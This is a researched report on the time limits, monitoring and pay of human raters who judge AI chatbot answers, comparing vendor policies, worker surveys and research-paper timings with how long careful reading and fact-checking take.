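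On paper, Mercor treats slow raters better than Handshake AI does. Mercor promises in its *Time Tracking & Pay Policies* to pay for legitimately logged time even if the work is poor. A person makes every decision to withhold pay, after examining the screenshots, activity logs and context. In the company's example, someone who logs six hours but does no project work for four of them is paid for two. Mercor also warns that anyone whose hours it has had to reduce shouldn't expect to stay on the project.

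Chris, a reality TV producer who worked for Mercor, described stricter monitoring to Dzieza. If he didn't type for a few minutes, the software prompted him to say whether he had been working, and he could lose pay for time it classed as "unproductive". Both accounts could be true if the software flags the time and a person then confirms the deduction.

This kind of monitoring could discourage checking in particular, because a rater reading a long report to verify one sentence may not type for ten minutes and so may look idle. A reviewer could see from the screenshots that the report was open, but the rater would have to trust the reviewer to notice, and could lose their place on the project otherwise. Mercor's policy doesn't specify how many minutes without activity count as idle.

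### Losing the project

Neither of these Mercor pages lists slowness as a violation, but workers told Dzieza that managers threatened to remove them for it. As deadlines approached on Chris's projects, managers warned people that they would lose their places if they didn't complete tasks quickly enough. He sometimes saw colleagues post in the project's chat that they had gone over the target time on a tricky task and hoped it would be all right, and the next day they were gone.

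Chris couldn't know why each of them left, and Mercor's projects often shrink or end without much notice. The threats are better evidence, because lawyers, designers, writers and scientists on the platform all complained of them. Even without proof of the reason, seeing this happen gave Chris grounds to hide his own overruns, and he did.

Raters on Google projects described a vaguer threat. In an interview with AWU-CWA and TechEquity, a contractor at Digitive called the AET "the almighty driver", especially amid layoffs. Raters there didn't know whether they were ahead of their colleagues or behind, and some pushed themselves until they burned out. In the survey, 14% of respondents said that the standards for keeping their job were completely clear, while 36% found them very unclear. Raters who don't know how slow is too slow may work faster than the vendor requires.

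The survey also found that 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those people received no pay during the suspension. AWU-CWA and TechEquity say vendors' automated systems often flag workers who miss certain targets, but they don't report how many of the suspensions were for slowness.

### How many raters say they need longer

The same survey is the main source of figures on how raters respond to time limits. Union members tested the questions before the survey went out to other data workers, and the organisations interviewed 15 of the 160 respondents for about an hour each.

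The survey's four figures on time pressure don't all describe the same group of people.

| Finding | Share | Share of whom | Number of people, if all 160 answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have to meet AETs | 69% | All respondents | 110 |
| Find AETs often too short to complete the task accurately | More than half | Those with AETs | At least 56 |
| Skip or escalate tasks at least once in a while because the AET is too short | More than 60% | Not stated, probably those with AETs | At least 67 |
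| Do so frequently every week | 33% | Not stated, probably those with AETs | 36 |

AWU-CWA and TechEquity don't say whether the last two figures are percentages of all respondents or only of workers with AETs, but they are probably the latter. Only about 110 of the 160 respondents had an AET. If the 60% referred to all 160, more than 96 people would have skipped or escalated tasks because of an AET, which is at least 87% of those who had one. That is possible, but only somewhat more than half of them said that their AETs were often too short.

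The true counts are probably lower than those in the table, because some respondents seem to have left questions blank. For example, 34% reported a disability, which would be 54 of 160 people, but the figure for workplace accommodations covers only 42.

If 36 people skip or escalate tasks every week because of the AET, they are a little under a quarter of the whole sample. The question also asked about the reason, so this is direct, though self-reported, evidence that time pressure leads raters to skip or escalate tasks.

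### Passing the task to someone else

Skipping a task can be the responsible choice when a rater can't check the answer in five minutes, because someone who knows the subject may be able to. Whether skipping improves the ratings depends on who receives the task next. If every careful rater skips a difficult task, it eventually reaches someone who is willing to judge it without checking.

Google restricted skipping in late 2024, when it changed its guidelines for Gemini raters to say "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters who didn't know the field had to add a note saying so, according to Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*, which relays internal correspondence seen by TechCrunch. They could still skip a task only if it was missing something essential, such as the whole prompt or answer, or if it contained harmful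 content that required a special consent form, so a lack of time wasn't a valid reason.

One contractor objected that skipping was supposed to improve accuracy by sending the task to someone with more expertise. Google didn't respond to TechCrunch's request for comment, but the change has a plausible justification. A person without medical training can still judge whether an answer about heart disease is clear and covers the whole question, and the note lets Google discount the rest of the rating. This justification is much weaker when a rater has only a few minutes and feels obliged to judge accuracy too.

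Raters in the industry were still skipping tasks when AWU-CWA and TechEquity ran their survey, months after the new rule. The two groups don't say how many of these raters were working on Gemini, so we can't tell from the figures whether the rule changed behaviour there. The rule was about expertise, and neither the two groups nor Techzine says Google introduced it to save time.

### Rushing and working for free

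Raters also say that short limits make them rush. The Telus rater said he had to hurry through videos because of the pay limit, and that this made it harder to be accurate. Salomons says the timers made him rush too. Neither account includes a comparison of ratings made with more and less time.

Chris, the Mercor worker, did the opposite and stopped the clock at the target time, then finished the work unpaid. He also turned off Insightful while he read instructions, to appear faster. He told Dzieza that he feared removal, so his account directly links the unpaid work to time pressure.

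Mercor tells workers to track all their project activity, so Chris was breaking its rules, though only he lost money by it. The client may have received better work as a result. But a manager who saw the log might take it as a reason to keep the target or cut it further.

### Asking a chatbot

Vendors punish raters more openly for using AI to do the work than for any other response to running out of time. Mercor lets its workers use language models to correct grammar and lightly polish their wording, but not to judge the quality of AI responses. Data companies sell human judgment, and training a model on AI-generated data can gradually make the model worse, an effect researchers call model collapse.

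The clearest link to time pressure comes from the retail expert whose target at Mercor fell from eight hours to three and a half. She told Dzieza that after the cuts, she turned off Insightful and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her request so that they couldn't answer it. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded AI-generated and, if it did, to make it sound more human. But she was writing difficult requests, so her account doesn't show that raters who compare answers do the same.

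In September 2026, 404 Media reported that contractors who help improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on various projects and obtained internal documents. One document indicates that such projects can involve more than ten thousand people. One contractor said that people used AI "all the time" and that "tons" in a group of thousands had been caught. Two of the three had worked for Mercor, which said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

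Cox's report doesn't connect the dismissals to time limits. One contractor shared what they presented as their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They said they had "needed a little boost" and had felt no joy in the job, which could equally mean that they were struggling to keep up or that they were bored. A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various companies, sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training, which a longer time limit wouldn't have fixed.

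Contractors who check other people's work for AI use watch for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and tasks finished very quickly. One of the documents forbids them to use AI detection software, which it calls unreliable, and tells them not to reveal why they suspect someone. It also tells them to judge the overall pattern, so speed alone shouldn't be enough to conclude that someone used AI. Still, a rater who hurries to meet a time target may look suspicious, and may never learn that speed was the reason.

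## What times do research papers report?

Research papers report times from about six seconds to nearly two hours per judgment. Much of that variation comes from how much the rater has to read, and some from how the researchers timed the work. These are times that raters actually took, whereas most production budgets are limits or targets. Raters can still take less time than a careful judgment needs.

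### From short dialogues to professional work

Comparing two short chatbot replies takes about a minute. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 professional annotators read dialogues of three to five turns, each with two possible replies, and picked the more helpful or more harmless reply or called a tie. The mean time was 57.4 seconds for helpfulness and 56.2 seconds for harmlessness, across 2,100 judgments of each kind. The researchers kept the dialogues short to avoid overloading annotators with context.

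The annotators took much longer to explain a choice than to make it. They later watched a replay of their clicks and described their reasoning aloud, which added 4.6 to 5.1 minutes per item. Written justifications, which projects such as Project Ohm require, could also take up much of a rater's time, although typing a few sentences isn't the same as talking through a replay.

Judgments are faster still when there is almost nothing to read or look up. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three students made 10,800 judgments of whether models' answers were correct. Each student spent about six hours making 3,600 judgments, or about six seconds per judgment. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants took about ten seconds per rating, including the time to read the caption.

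Comparing long answers can take several minutes. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four annotators compared pairs of answers to deliberately difficult questions about news articles, Wikipedia pages and similar documents. Just choosing between two answers took 419 seconds, or about seven minutes. The annotators highlighted about 415 words per answer on average, so a typical pair probably had more than 800 words. Reading that much takes about three and a half minutes at an ordinary 230 words a minute, which leaves about the same amount of time for the question and the decision.

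When the annotators also marked the passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons for each, the time rose only to 455 seconds. They marked about ten passages and ticked about 40 boxes per pair, and the extra 36 seconds allows less than a second for each of those actions. The marking must therefore have replaced some of what annotators did in the plain version, such as rereading before they chose. CH-Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation. They say recording reasons adds little time because people already have to think them through to choose between two long answers. The annotators in He and colleagues' study had to reconstruct their reasons afterward, which may be why explaining added so much more time.

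In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US physicians compared pairs of AI answers to questions in their own specialties. They took a median of 127 seconds to rate each pair on five dimensions, including accuracy and completeness. The paper's example pair, about blood tests after weight-loss surgery, contains roughly 600 words, which would take an ordinary reader a little over two and a half minutes. If that pair is typical, at least half of the ratings took less time than an ordinary reader would need to read both answers. Specialists can skim what they already know, but they can't have looked much up in that time.

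In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), annotators compared answers about code on seven dimensions. Several told interviewers that they sometimes skimmed parts of especially long answers and relied on rules of thumb to choose, so measured times for long texts probably understate how long a full reading takes.

### Ten minutes with the sources supplied

OpenAI's WebGPT project is the closest published match to the job of judging factual answers. Its model searched the web and wrote paragraph-length answers with extracts from the pages it had used. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) reports about 21,500 comparisons of such answers, mostly by contractors at the vendor Surge AI, which took around ten minutes each on average. OpenAI paid the contractors by the hour, so they didn't lose money by being careful.

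In the full procedure, the rater read both answers and their references, rated how trustworthy the sources were, marked how well the evidence supported each claim, and then gave a final rating that took all of this into account. For most of the project, OpenAI required all of these steps on only 10% of comparisons and required only the final rating on the rest.

The raters also didn't have to do their own research. They judged whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported a claim, because the researchers thought that independent fact-checking would be difficult and subjective. The ten-minute average is therefore for checking with the evidence already on the screen. Some of Google's raters may get ten minutes to check answers without references, which is harder.

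### Over an hour, or about three minutes

The longest times come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Experts saw a request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the pieces and wrote detailed justifications. Some tasks involved spreadsheets, slide decks, videos or engineering drawings, so a grader often had to open and inspect several files.

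Each comparison took over an hour on average. OpenAI's monitoring software recorded an average of 109 minutes the first time an expert graded a given question. Professionals needed an estimated 404 minutes to do the same tasks, so judging the work took about 27% as long as producing it. The 109-minute average is close to Project Ohm's 110-minute maximum.

This kind of grading is hard to scale. For its main results, OpenAI took three outputs from each model on each of 220 tasks and had three experts grade every output, or 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour each, testing one model takes about one working year of expert time.

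Even with that much time, the experts often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each grading as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. They then calculated the agreement between two experts as:

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

H₁ and H₂ are the two experts' scores. Opposite choices count as 0 agreement, and a tie against a preference counts as 0.5. Agreement averaged 71%, compared with 50% for two people choosing winners by coin toss. An automated grader built on OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with the experts 66% of the time, though it did worse on the outputs of capable OpenAI models.

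Nakano and colleagues also gave half credit when only one rater was neutral, and found 73% agreement between raters who took ten minutes. GDPval's extra hour may still have been useful, because the work was more complicated and the experts also judged style and layout, on which careful people can reasonably differ.

Lawyers on another project compared professional work far more quickly. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had practising lawyers judge AI-written work on 30 legal tasks, either by comparing two versions or by scoring one against a rubric. The lawyers spent 242 hours on 1,530 comparisons and 1,539 rubric scores, not counting 56 records of more than 30 minutes. Comparisons took less than half as long as rubric scores, which puts a ceiling on their average time. If c is the average minutes per comparison and r the average per rubric score, then r is more than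 2c, and:

14,520 minutes = 1,530c + 1,539r > 4,608c

So c is less than about 3.2 minutes. The faster method was also better at recovering the quality order the researchers had built into the versions, with a success rate of 0.669 per judgment, compared with 0.542 for rubric scores.

Several things could explain why GDPval's experts took so much longer than these lawyers. The lawyers were advised to spend no more than 20 minutes on an evaluation, and the researchers excluded the longest records from the total. Each task also had about 51 comparisons, so a lawyer may have seen the same task several times and needed to study the background only once. GDPval's 109-minute figure covers only an expert's first encounter with a question.

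Comparing two items isn't always faster than scoring one at a time. The image-caption study found no significant difference, because raters had to read roughly twice as much for a comparison. It cites an earlier test on artworks in which a direct rating took 27 seconds and a comparison took 10. Comparisons seem to save the most time when deciding on a score is hard and looking at a second item is quick.

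The earliest detailed timings here come from an OpenAI project on summarising novels. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) estimates that raters took 2.5 minutes to read a passage of about 600 tokens (roughly 450 words) and another 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it. The table lists these times alongside more recent ones.

| Source | What the raters judged | Raters | Time per judgment | Method of timing |
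|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Flaw or Artifact?* | Whether a model's answer was correct | 3 students | About 6 seconds | Calculated from approximate total hours |
| *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* | A caption for an image | 8 participants | About 10 seconds | Average, reading included |
| He and colleagues | Two replies to a dialogue of 3 to 5 turns | 32 professional annotators | 56 to 57 seconds | Interface logs without pauses over 30 seconds |
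| Feng and colleagues | Two clinical answers, on five dimensions | 149 physicians | 127 seconds | Median submission time |
| Yang and colleagues | Two pieces of legal work | Practising lawyers | Under about 3.2 minutes | Calculated from total hours, without records over 30 minutes |
| Wu and colleagues | Two summaries of a 450-word passage | Trained raters | 4 minutes, or 1.8 in sets of three | Timing data, reading included |
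| CH-Wang and colleagues | Two long answers | 4 annotators | 7 minutes, or 7.6 with marked passages | Logs without outliers |
| Nakano and colleagues | Two paragraph-length answers with references | 56 contractors | About 10 minutes | Approximate average |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professional work, often with files | Experts in the occupation | Over an hour, or 109 minutes at first grading | Monitoring software |

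### Reading once and comparing several times

In the book project, reading the passage took longer than comparing the summaries. OpenAI therefore usually asked for three comparisons per passage, so that the rater read it only once. If reading takes R minutes and each of n comparisons takes C minutes, then:

time per comparison = R/n + C

If R is 2.5 minutes and C is 1.5 minutes, a single comparison takes 4 minutes, while three comparisons take about 2.3 minutes each. Wu and colleagues measured an even shorter time for each of the three, 1.8 minutes. They suggest this is because the three comparisons usually involved only three summaries, each compared with the other two, so the rater had fewer to read than the six in three separate pairs.

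Ranking three summaries gives less information than three unrelated choices. If a rater prefers A to B and B to C, the choice between A and C adds nothing. Three summaries have six possible orders, so a full ranking carries log₂(6), or about 2.6, bits of information, compared with 3 bits from three unrelated choices. The errors are also correlated, since a rater who misreads the passage may get all three comparisons wrong.

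Wu and colleagues also say that a set of three comparisons generally took 10 to 15 minutes, or 3.3 to 5 minutes each. That is longer than for the short passages, where a set took about 5.4 minutes. The longer time probably applies to later stages of the project, when raters compared summaries of 10 to 13 earlier summaries joined together. The joined texts could be two to three times as long as a passage.

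Splitting up the books saved far more time than grouping the comparisons. A rater needed over 12 hours to read a whole book, so judging one summary would have taken more than a day's work. But after the split, raters at the later stages checked a summary only against the shorter summaries it was based on. If one of those was wrong, raters would accept a summary that repeated its error.

OpenAI took the grouping further when it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. As *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes, raters ranked between four and nine outputs for each request, and the reward model learned from every possible pair. The number of pairs from K outputs is:

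pairs = K(K − 1)/2

Ranking four outputs compares 6 pairs, and ranking nine compares 36. If a rater spent 18 minutes ranking nine outputs, the developer could report 30 seconds per comparison, even though the rater had read for much longer than that before making any choice. The ranking would carry about 18.5 bits of information, roughly half of the 36 bits that 36 unrelated choices would provide. So a time per comparison means little without the number of outputs the rater saw at once.

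### How the timing method changes the result

Reported times can more than double when they include reading. Short-passage comparisons in the book project took 1.5 minutes without reading time and 4 minutes with it. A vendor that budgeted 1.5 minutes per comparison would leave raters no time to read the passage.

Researchers also have to decide how to treat breaks. He et al. removed idle pauses of more than 30 seconds so that the result would reflect active work. As with Mercor's tracking software, though, the log may not show whether the rater was away or reading, and 30 seconds is enough to read more than 100 words. The rule probably matters little for short dialogues, but it could remove much of the checking time when raters have to study a long document.

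CH-Wang and colleagues dropped entire items if the time they took was more than 1.5 interquartile ranges from the median. The interquartile range is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. In practice, such a rule mostly removes long times, because a time can't fall below zero.

The rule can lower the mean considerably. The illustrative task times from the discussion of caps have a mean of 40 minutes, a median of 29 and a σ of 0.8. Their 25th and 75th percentiles are about 17 and 50 minutes, so the rule removes everything above roughly 78 minutes and nothing at the bottom. This excludes about 11% of the tasks, and the mean of the rest is 30 minutes. That is the better estimate if the long times were due to breaks, but if those tasks were difficult, it understates the average working time by a quarter. CH-Wang and colleagues' times may have been less spread out, in which case the effect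 on their seven-minute figure would be smaller.

The legal study has the same problem. The 56 records that Yang and colleagues left out lasted at least 30 minutes each, or at least 28 hours in all. The remaining records total 242 hours. If all of the excluded time was real work, the lawyers spent at least about 12% more time than that total.

Feng and colleagues excluded 18 ratings that physicians submitted in under ten seconds, to ensure that the physicians behind the remaining ratings had had enough time to review both answers. People can read only about 40 words in ten seconds, so the rule excludes ratings from people who clicked without reading, but not from those who read one answer and glanced at the other. A stricter limit would have been hard to set, because a specialist may spot a dangerous error in the opening lines.

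Reported times also depend on whether a paper uses the mean or the median. In He and colleagues' data, the median was 47 to 48 seconds, about ten seconds below the mean, because a few slow judgments pull the mean up. Feng and colleagues report only a median, 127 seconds, so the physicians' mean time was probably longer. The median better describes an ordinary task, but a vendor needs the mean to work out how many hours to pay for.

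GDPval's method pushes the time up instead. Its 109-minute figure excludes repeat gradings of the same question, which are presumably quicker because the expert already knows the request and the files. The figure suits someone who has to review a piece of work once, but it would be too high for a vendor planning to give the same expert nine versions of the same report.

### Turning a price into minutes

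When no one publishes a time, a price can give a rough idea of it. In September 2023, Google Cloud's labelling service charged $90 to $129 for 1,000 units of text classification, with 50 words to a unit. The midpoint is about 11 cents per 50 words. A comparison of two summaries of a Reddit post, with an average of 304 words to read in total, would therefore cost about $0.67. The time this pays for is:

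minutes = 60 × price × (1 − vendor's share) ÷ hourly pay

At $15 an hour, $0.67 pays for 2.7 minutes if all of it goes to the rater. The vendor has to cover its own costs, so the paid time is actually shorter. The shares in the table are assumptions, since Google's price doesn't show how much the raters received.

| Vendor's share of the price | Time at $15 an hour | Time at $75 an hour |
|---|---|---|
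| None | 2.7 minutes | 32 seconds |
| 30% | 1.9 minutes | 23 seconds |
| 50% | 1.3 minutes | 16 seconds |

Reading the post and both summaries, 304 words in total, takes about 1.3 minutes. If the vendor keeps half the price, a rater paid $15 an hour has time to read them but no time to decide between the summaries. At $75 an hour, the price doesn't cover the reading time, so it can't have been meant for specialists paid at that rate.

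Using a per-word rate also means assuming that only length affects how long a text takes to judge. Two short medical answers with a dozen checkable claims would be assigned the same total as two poems of equal length. This is a reasonable simplification for summaries of a Reddit post, because everything the rater needs is on the page.

Estimating hours from a dollar total depends heavily on the hourly rate. Yang and colleagues value the lawyers' time at about $48,500, using $1,000 an hour for people from partner law firms and $125 an hour for those who came through Snorkel AI, a data company. Dividing the total by the higher rate gives 48.5 hours, and dividing it by the lower rate gives 388. The lawyers' records show 242 hours, which is consistent with a mix of the two rates. A dollar total can therefore rule out some very long times, but time records are more precise.

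### What developers disclose

Three of these times come from OpenAI's work on book summaries, WebGPT and GDPval. Researchers at Amazon Web Services ran the study of short dialogues with colleagues from two universities, and two of the four researchers who did the study of marked passages work at Microsoft. All five papers describe research projects or a benchmark, and none shows how long raters spend on the comparisons used to train a current commercial chatbot.

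Papers about released models give less information about rating times. The InstructGPT paper's data appendix gives the number of requests, their length in tokens, the average number per customer and their languages, but not the time per ranking. OpenAI probably had this information, because the paper's picture of the rating screen includes a clock labelled "Total time". The Llama 2 paper doesn't give the time per comparison either.

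Developers may have commercial reasons to leave such times out, because anyone who knows the number of comparisons and the average time can work out how much labour went into a model. For WebGPT, about 21,500 comparisons at ten minutes each come to roughly 3,600 hours.

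## How long does it take to read and fact-check a long answer?

Reading two 500-word answers takes an average adult about four minutes. Checking every factual claim in them takes about an hour, even if someone else has already collected the sources. A rater with three minutes therefore can't finish reading, and a rater with 15 minutes can check only a few claims properly. A specialist can take hours to check one difficult claim in the long research reports that AI systems now write.

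### Four minutes of reading

Marc Brysbaert of Ghent University combined 190 studies of reading speed in a 2019 meta-analysis. The 17,887 participants read for pleasure or comprehension and didn't have to memorise anything (Warren, 2019, *Most comprehensive review to date finds the average person’s reading speed*). Most adults read English non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute, with an average of 238 (SCOPE, *Does reading speed matter?*). Results varied widely in studies that used very short passages but were closer to the average in those with longer texts, so 238 words a minute is a reasonable figure for answers of several hundred words.

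At 238 words a minute, reading two 500-word answers once takes 4.2 minutes. A reader at the slow end of the range needs 5.7 minutes, and one at the fast end needs 3.3. Some Google raters had three-minute deadlines, though possibly for shorter answers. In three minutes, even the fast reader wouldn't finish both 500-word answers, and the average reader would be less than halfway through the second. People can skim faster than this, but they take in less.

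With a longer limit, the time left for each factual claim is:

seconds per claim = 60 × (T − W/238 − J) ÷ N

Here T is the time limit in minutes, W is the number of words to read, J is the time in minutes for instructions and a written justification, and N is the number of claims. The table assumes two 500-word answers with ten checkable claims each.

| Limit | Left after one reading | Per claim, if J is zero | Per claim, if J is 3 minutes |
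|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | Nothing, with 286 words unread | None | None |
| 10 minutes | 5.8 minutes | 17 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 15 minutes | 10.8 minutes | 32 seconds | 23 seconds |
| 30 minutes | 25.8 minutes | 77 seconds | 68 seconds |

These figures make the time limits look more adequate than they are, because a rater comparing two answers usually has to reread parts of both. For example, CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators took about seven minutes just to choose between two long answers, with the source document supplied.

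Ten claims per answer is also a fairly low estimate. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to split 170 AI answers into single statements and got an average of 11.3 per answer. Finer splitting gives many more. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) counted 26 to 41 facts in AI-written biographies that averaged only about 110 to 155 words, but some were as small as "ASAP is a TV show".

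### From ten seconds to several minutes per claim

Niwa and colleagues also recorded how long the checking took. Their questions were about misleading information from Japanese social media, such as whether people have to pay to call an ambulance. For each claim, an automated search collected up to ten web pages from a list of approved sites. Three professional annotators read the pages in order until they could decide, then recorded their verdict, the claim's importance to the question and the passage they relied on. They spent 294 hours on 5,856 judgments, or about three minutes on each.

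At that pace, checking the 20 claims in the example would take an hour, but a 15-minute timer leaves only 10.8 minutes for it. A rater might save some time by not recording passages, but would also have to find the sources. The researchers left out PDF files because documents of dozens of pages would have taken too long to check. The supplied pages didn't settle 29% of the claims.

An older project suggests a similar pace. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) reports that checking each ChatGPT answer took 15 to 30 minutes, even with software doing some of the preliminary work. The 94 answers averaged 73 words and contained 678 claims in total, so each claim took roughly two to four minutes. That time includes correcting errors, which most raters don't have to do.

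Min and colleagues' fact-checkers seem to have spent much less time on each claim. The researchers paid $4 per biography and $15 to $25 an hour, which implies about 10 to 16 minutes per biography and 17 to 28 seconds per fact. The fact-checkers used only Wikipedia, and they checked three biographies of the same person together to save time. The time per fact was also short partly because the facts were so small, and splitting a text more finely doesn't make the whole text quicker to check. At the same pace per word, 1,000 words of biography would take about 70 to 115 minutes.

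Checking is much faster when the evidence is in one short document. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 members of the public judged details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the details were wrong. People who had the full article took an average of 45.8 seconds per correct judgment. Those who saw only the three most relevant paragraphs took 33.0 seconds, and those who saw another AI system's explanation 25.4 seconds.

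The AI explanation saved time, but the study's averages for accuracy and acceptance imply that people caught only about 40% of the wrong details with it, compared with about 74% with the full article and 81% with the three paragraphs. People were about equally confident in all three groups.

Annotators for *MUCH* (2025) worked the fastest, marking roughly 350 claims an hour as correct or incorrect. That is about ten seconds per claim, so they can't have searched for and read a source for each one.

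| Source | What people checked | Time per claim | Time for 20 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MUCH* | Claims in AI answers | 10 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Min and colleagues | Very small facts, against Wikipedia | 17 to 28 seconds | 6 to 9 minutes |
| Irons and colleagues | Details from an article, with an AI explanation | 25 seconds | 8 minutes |
| Irons and colleagues | The same, with three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 11 minutes |
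| Irons and colleagues | The same, with the full article | 46 seconds | 15 minutes |
| *Factcheck-Bench* | Claims in short answers, with software's help | 2 to 4 minutes | 42 to 83 minutes |
| Niwa and colleagues | Claims in AI answers, with up to ten web pages | 3 minutes | 60 minutes |

A 15-minute timer allows 32 seconds per claim, almost exactly what people needed when someone had picked out the right paragraphs for them. A rater who starts with two chatbot answers and a search engine is closer to the situations in the last two rows of the table. At that pace, only Project Ohm's 110-minute cap would leave enough time, among the reported limits for comparing answers.

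### Answers with citations and research reports

Citations save raters from having to search for sources, but raters still have to read the cited pages. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), 34 annotators rated the fluency and usefulness of answers from AI search engines, then judged how well the citations supported them. Each answer with citations took about four minutes. The researchers paid $1.00 for each answer with citations and $0.38 for each one without, based on $15 an hour, so they evidently expected an answer without citations to take about a minute and a half. Checking the citations therefore took more than half of the time.

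Four minutes is short because the annotators didn't have to check whether the cited page was correct, so a sentence that matched its source could still be false.

How an answer uses its sources also affects how long it takes to check. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) compared systems that quote their sources with systems that reword, condense and combine them. People found the reworded answers more useful, but took up to three times as long to verify the cited information. They only had to check that a quotation wasn't taken out of context, but for a reworded sentence they also had to check that it still meant the same thing as the source. If a vendor sets one time limit for both kinds of answer, raters have less time to spare on the reworded ones.

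Research reports that AI systems write after searching and combining many sources are the extreme case. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found in *DeepFact* that such a report can contain hundreds of checkable statements and that checking a hard one can take hours. Even at three minutes per statement, a report with 200 of them would take ten hours to check.

The researchers asked PhD students to check about 40 claims per report, on questions from their own specialties. The experts spent more than 400 hours on 621 claims from 15 reports, or about 39 minutes per claim. That total includes several rounds of rechecking, so a single judgment took less time.

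Working alone in the first round, the experts correctly judged 60.8% of a hidden set of claims that the researchers already knew to be right or wrong. Four out of five of these claims contained a planted error, so the experts must have missed one in at least about half of the claims they misjudged. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after they reviewed evidence from three successively stronger AI checkers. The checkers' evidence helped, but extra time may have helped too, since the experts saw the same claims repeatedly.

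### Why a date is quicker than a dose

The quickest claims to check have a single answer that is easy to find. If a chatbot dates Michael Jackson's film *Moonwalker* to 1983, one search shows that it came out in 1988.

To check a drug dose, a rater has to find the number in a reference work and then confirm that it applies to the person in the question, because the right dose depends on the condition, the patient's kidney function and the other medicines they take. An answer may give the correct standard dose but leave out the exception that matters, and a rater who looks up only the number would miss the omission.

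Claims that something didn't happen are also slow to check, because no single sentence confirms them. To confirm that an actor never appeared in a particular film, for example, the checker may have to read a whole page to make sure the film isn't mentioned. Claims about current policy or company products can go out of date. Niwa and colleagues judged that the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time, so a source that looks accurate may be too old.

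A summary of a disputed literature is the hardest to check. A claim such as "Most studies find no effect" may have a real citation, but Huang and colleagues point out that the cited paper may be outdated, contested or cherry-picked. The checker has to know which other papers exist and how much weight they deserve. Even a small mismatch in expertise slowed their annotators. For instance, a specialist in training language models with reinforcement learning was slower and less accurate on a report about models that retrieve documents.

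Professional fact-checkers also find it easier to check topics they know well. In the interviews for *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023), they said that they first look for an existing check of the claim, then gather documents, and often call experts about broader claims. *Specious Sites* (2023), a study of unreliable news websites, cites earlier work to say that fact-checking a story takes hours. Those hours aren't a fair target for a rater, because a news story usually contains more than one claim and a fact-checker has to be sure enough to publish.

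Volunteers check claims less thoroughly than professionals. According to *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (2020), a professional checking a claim about shopping will confirm the year, find out how shops and websites count purchases, and separate the figures by country. A volunteer will probably search the web and trust the general impression. Volunteers' checking times formed two clusters, one for claims they could judge by common sense, such as a claim that a shark was swimming on a Houston freeway, and another for claims that probably needed investigation.

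### Checking only some of the claims

A rater doesn't always need to verify everything to choose the better answer, because a claim that both answers make can't favour either one. Suppose the two answers in the example share six of their ten claims. The rater then has only eight to check, four from each answer. At three minutes each, that takes 24 minutes, which is still more than twice the time left on a 15-minute timer.

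Another shortcut is to check only the claims that directly answer the question. These made up 25% of the claims in Niwa and colleagues' data. In the example, that would be five of the 20 claims, which would take 15 minutes to check. But 72% of the false claims found in the data were in the rest of the answer. Many of those errors may have been trivial, and a rater short of time is right to start with the main point. Still, this method can't show that an answer is accurate overall.

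The rater could also pick claims at random. In 10.8 minutes, there is time to check three at three minutes each. If k of the 20 claims are false, the chance of finding at least one of them is:

chance = 1 − [(20 − k)(19 − k)(18 − k)] ÷ (20 × 19 × 18)

About 21% of the claims that Niwa and colleagues could settle were false. At that rate, about four of the 20 claims would be false, and a rater who checks three at random would have a 51% chance of finding at least one. The answers in their study came from older models, such as GPT-3.5 and an early GPT-4, and current models probably make fewer mistakes. If only one of the 20 claims is false, the chance falls to 15%. So as models improve, a rater has to check more claims to find an error.

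A rater who can spot suspicious claims can improve on these odds by checking those first. But *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* reports that volunteers and crowdworkers were poor at judging how hard a claim was to check, so raters may also struggle to decide which claims to spend their few minutes on.

### Google's "quick web search"

Google's 2023 guidelines limited how much checking Bard raters had to do. Alba reported that raters were to look for misleading content "based on your current knowledge or quick web search". When they assessed how helpful an answer was, they did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check".

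The *Moonwalker* date was one of Google's own examples. In its guidelines, Google acknowledged that the date was wrong but called the error minor in an answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?". Alex Hanna, a former Google AI ethicist, objected that it was "still troubling" for a chatbot to get main facts wrong. Google's approach seems reasonable here, since a film date that is five years off matters little to a reader who wants to know who Jackson was.

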